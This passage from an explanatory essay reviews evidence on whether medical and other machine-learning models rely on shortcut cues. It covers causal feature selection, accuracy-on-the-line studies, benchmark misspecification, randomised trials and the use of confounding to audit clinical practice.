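In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original setting and the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models in the new setting. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that had such features. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than standard methods trained on the arguably causal features. The researchers trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 to check whether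 misclassified features could explain those results.

A model that uses a shortcut can outperform one that doesn't, even after the shortcut weakens. Suppose half the patients are ill, a sign of disease gives the right answer for 80% of patients, and a hospital cue does so for 90%. Suppose also that the sign and the cue are independent within the ill and healthy groups. In the original setting, the best model uses both but follows the cue whenever they disagree.

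| Patients for whom the cue is right in the new setting | Accuracy with the cue and the sign | Accuracy with the sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as at home | 90% | 80% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

The two models are equally accurate when the cue is right 80% of the time. The model without the cue does better only below that point, when the cue has lost more than a quarter of its advantage over a coin toss. Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern in experiments on synthetic data, where causal features did best only after a strong shift. Their real datasets apparently contained no shift that strong.

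The causal sets were often very small, which weakens the comparison. The causal models for predicting deaths in hospital used only five of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common outcome. These models may have performed worse because they had too little information. The larger sets of arguably causal features did better, but they never clearly outperformed the full set.

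The more important weakness is that the tasks tested models in new settings but did not test their use for new decisions. If doctors in both settings treat asthmatic patients intensively, rating asthma as protective improves a model's accuracy in both. Nastl and Hardt themselves name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as one of two tasks where other research suggests that causal methods would help. Their result is strong evidence about whether forecasts remain accurate between similar places, but it has little bearing on the asthma problem.

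Later evidence is mixed. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), a model with all the features explained 76.1% of the variation in length of hospital stay in one dataset, and the same type of model with 21 causally selected features explained 74.5%. In another analysis, the paper attributes a model's performance to detecting how hospitals took measurements instead of patients' risk, because different measurements were missing for patients with and without an injury. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) presents causal selection as a way to help clinical models transfer, partly because it produces simpler models.

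### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on its home data with its accuracy on data from another source. On most datasets, models that did better at home also did better elsewhere, and the two accuracies lay close to a straight line after a standard rescaling. If shortcuts were a serious problem, we might expect the models that fit their home data best to do worst elsewhere.

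| Home data and new data | Models | Share of variation explained by the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs and a later remake of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, earlier and later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, old and new locations (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, old and new locations (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

A close fit means that the models kept roughly the same ranking, which is what a developer choosing between them needs to know. It doesn't mean that they kept their accuracy, because all of them can lose ten points and still lie on a line.

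*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to work in new settings, using seven datasets. When implemented carefully, ordinary training performed as well as the best of these methods.

Networks may also learn the proper feature alongside the shortcut. In the example of the shadow and the marker, the weight on the shadow is small but has the right sign, so the model still ranks patients correctly if nobody has a marker. Kina and Petersen's network behaved a little like this, since it ranked patients much better once they had adjusted its scores for chest drains. Deep feature reweighting, which keeps the network and retrains only its last layer, also depends on the network having learned the proper feature. A shortcut may therefore be easier to repair than it seems, if someone knows about it and has suitable data.

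The least encouraging results came from hospital data. Miller and colleagues also tested models that detect breast-cancer tissue in microscope slides, using slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The researchers attribute the differences between the hospitals' slides mainly to staining and imaging, the same acquisition cues that Howard and colleagues found in cancer slides.

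### Whether the benchmarks test the right changes

A benchmark can reveal that a model depends on a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in the test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which a change of setting will reveal such dependence. They showed that under these conditions there is no accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that are more accurate in the original setting are also more accurate in the new one. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed this pattern, and they conclude that those benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a model resists spurious correlations.

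Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses the chest drain to illustrate the problem. The drain still predicts the diagnosis at any hospital whose X-rays mostly show patients after treatment.

This reply removes much of the reassurance that Miller and colleagues' results seemed to offer, but it doesn't show that harmful changes are common. The builders of these benchmarks looked for realistic changes of place, time and equipment, and most of the changes they found did not reverse the ranking of models. An optimist can fairly take that as a sign that many ordinary changes are mild, but neither side has a random sample of the changes that models meet in use.

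In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets in which the ranking of models by accuracy reverses on data from a new source. They pointed out that researchers who choose models by their accuracy on data from the original source will never see the ones that do best elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt chose their models largely in this way, but if anything that should have disadvantaged the models with all the features, since they had more shortcuts available. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that label errors, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original source and accuracy elsewhere negative. Medical labels taken from bills or written reports often contain such errors.

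An average can also hide a reversal. In an invented example, 77% of the patients at a new hospital belong to group S and 23% to group R. Model B is better than model A at the home hospital.

| | Group S (77%) | Group R (23%) | All patients at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| Model B | 68% | 90% | 73% |

Model B looks better at the new hospital too, although it is worse for more than three-quarters of the patients.

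Salaudeen and colleagues searched for groups like S in real data. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the images from the fifth collection, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the original four. The researchers then used an optimisation program to search for a subset of these images on which models that did better on the original four collections did worse. The subset they found contained 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, and had a correlation of −0.60.

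The researchers selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another, so the program was not bound to find a negative correlation just because it was looking for one. Randomly chosen images kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had only a weak one. The method also found much less reversal in some collections. In one made up of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation contained 250 of 3,929 images.

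A correlation of −0.60 does not show how many patients a better model would misdiagnose; in the invented example, group S loses only two percentage points. The correlation also does not prove that a shortcut was responsible. If the new hospital defined "abnormal" slightly differently, models that had learned the home hospital's rules most closely would also do worse. The preprint states that accuracy on the line is "often" a result of averaging over different kinds of case, while the published abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues states only that it "can be", which fits the evidence better.

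MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital may be the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. For text models, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that a test on new data captures the failures a model would have in use. It compares the results of such tests on question-answering models with shortcuts that researchers had already documented.

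### What randomising removes

Data from randomised trials are less prone to artefacts caused by past decisions, but only for the decision that the researchers randomise. Suppose a trial assigned pneumonia patients to intensive or ordinary care at random. With the earlier figures, 8% of the asthmatics in intensive care would die, compared with 20% of those in ordinary care. A model that received the treatment as a feature could learn both risks, and asthma would no longer look protective for patients without intensive care.

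A randomised trial assigns only the treatment at random. Asthma, age, income, hospital and scanner remain correlated with one another and with the outcome, much as they are in ordinary records. A model that predicts patients' outcomes from these features is still learning from observational data, even though the records come from a trial.

Suppose a trial has 100 patients at each of two clinics, and 60 recover at one and 30 at the other because the second clinic takes sicker people. Researchers randomise the treatment within each clinic, so it is independent of the clinic. The clinic still predicts recovery, though, and a model that recognises only the clinic has an AUC of

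0.5 + (60/90 − 40/110) / 2 = 0.65.

Within either clinic, its AUC is 0.50. In another trial at other clinics, it would have nothing to go on.

People who join trials also differ from those who don't, so a trial's result can fail to transfer even when the effect is causal. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seemed to improve pupils' results in Tennessee but did so much less in California. The Tennessee experiment assigned pupils to classes at random, so confounding by who chose small classes can't explain its finding. The effect probably depended on local conditions.

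Testing a model trained on observational data in a clinical trial can expose a shortcut. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example about lung-cancer risk. A model without causal constraints predicted better than a causally constrained model in the observational study it was trained on, but worse in a clinical trial, where the features were related to each other differently.

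Proxy artefacts also occur in designed datasets. The labels in SNLI were fixed in advance, much as they would be in an experiment, but cues to them still appeared because people write false sentences differently from true ones. The hazard arises whenever something other than the intended signal connects the features to the label. Observational data are especially exposed because nobody controls those connections.

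### Confounding as evidence about medical practice

Lengerich and colleagues take a third position. They agree that confounding is everywhere in medical records, but call it an "analytical opportunity". They use the traces that treatment leaves in the data to find where doctors might treat patients better, rather than trying to remove them all.

Lengerich and colleagues' main example is creatinine. Two widely used severity scores for intensive care have a cut-off at 3.5 milligrams per decilitre. One of them, APACHE II, assumes that risk keeps rising with creatinine. In the newest Boston records, however, the risk of death peaks at about 3.5 and then falls. A developer who wants to predict risk without treatment should worry about that fall. Lengerich and colleagues ask whether the treatment that patients receive above the cut-off would also save lives if doctors began it earlier.

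Suppose the risk without treatment is five percentage points for each unit of creatinine, and treatment brings anyone's risk to 15%. Treatment helps every patient above 3 units. If doctors wait until 5, patients at 4 have a 20% risk instead of 15%. The recorded risk climbs to 25% just below 5 units, then drops to 15%. The curve therefore shows where doctors start treatment and where they might be starting too late.

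This use of the data avoids the mistake that would result from using a prediction model, because nobody treats the low risk of the sickest patients as a reason to withhold care. But using the curve to improve treatment requires more evidence, since a treatment that helps patients with very high creatinine could be useless or harmful for those in the middle of the range. Lengerich and colleagues reasonably offer the method as a way to explore data and suggest questions for further studies.

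The third position is compatible with the general argument. A low recorded risk among intensively treated patients is useful for auditing a hospital's practice but dangerous for deciding whom to send home. The same records, and even the same fitted model, can be used for both purposes.

### When the hazard is large or small

A cue does harm only if the model depends on it and the cue's association with the outcome changes once the model is in use. Several conditions affect how likely these are to occur together.

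| Condition | Larger hazard | Smaller hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the prediction | It will change the treatment or other decision that shaped the labels | It is a forecast that leaves the outcome alone |
| Source of the association | Local habits, equipment or ways of collecting data | A stable fact, such as the meaning of a word |
| Competing signal | The real signal is faint, noisy or hard to learn | The real signal is strong and easy to learn |
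| New setting | The association disappears or reverses | The same kinds of case occur in different proportions |
| Cases that break the link | Few or none in the training data | Many, with the cue recorded |

A model's purpose matters most when treatment has affected the labels, which is why the pneumonia model could be useful to an insurer but not to a doctor deciding which patients to send home.

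For scanners, hospitals and backgrounds, the size of the change matters more. A cue whose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% may still be worth using, as Nastl and Hardt's results suggest, but a fall to 50% can make a good model useless, as happened to some of the breast-tissue models. Developers seldom know beforehand how large the fall will be at a new hospital, but they can often find out by testing the model on a few hundred of its patients, with separate results for those with and without the suspected cue.
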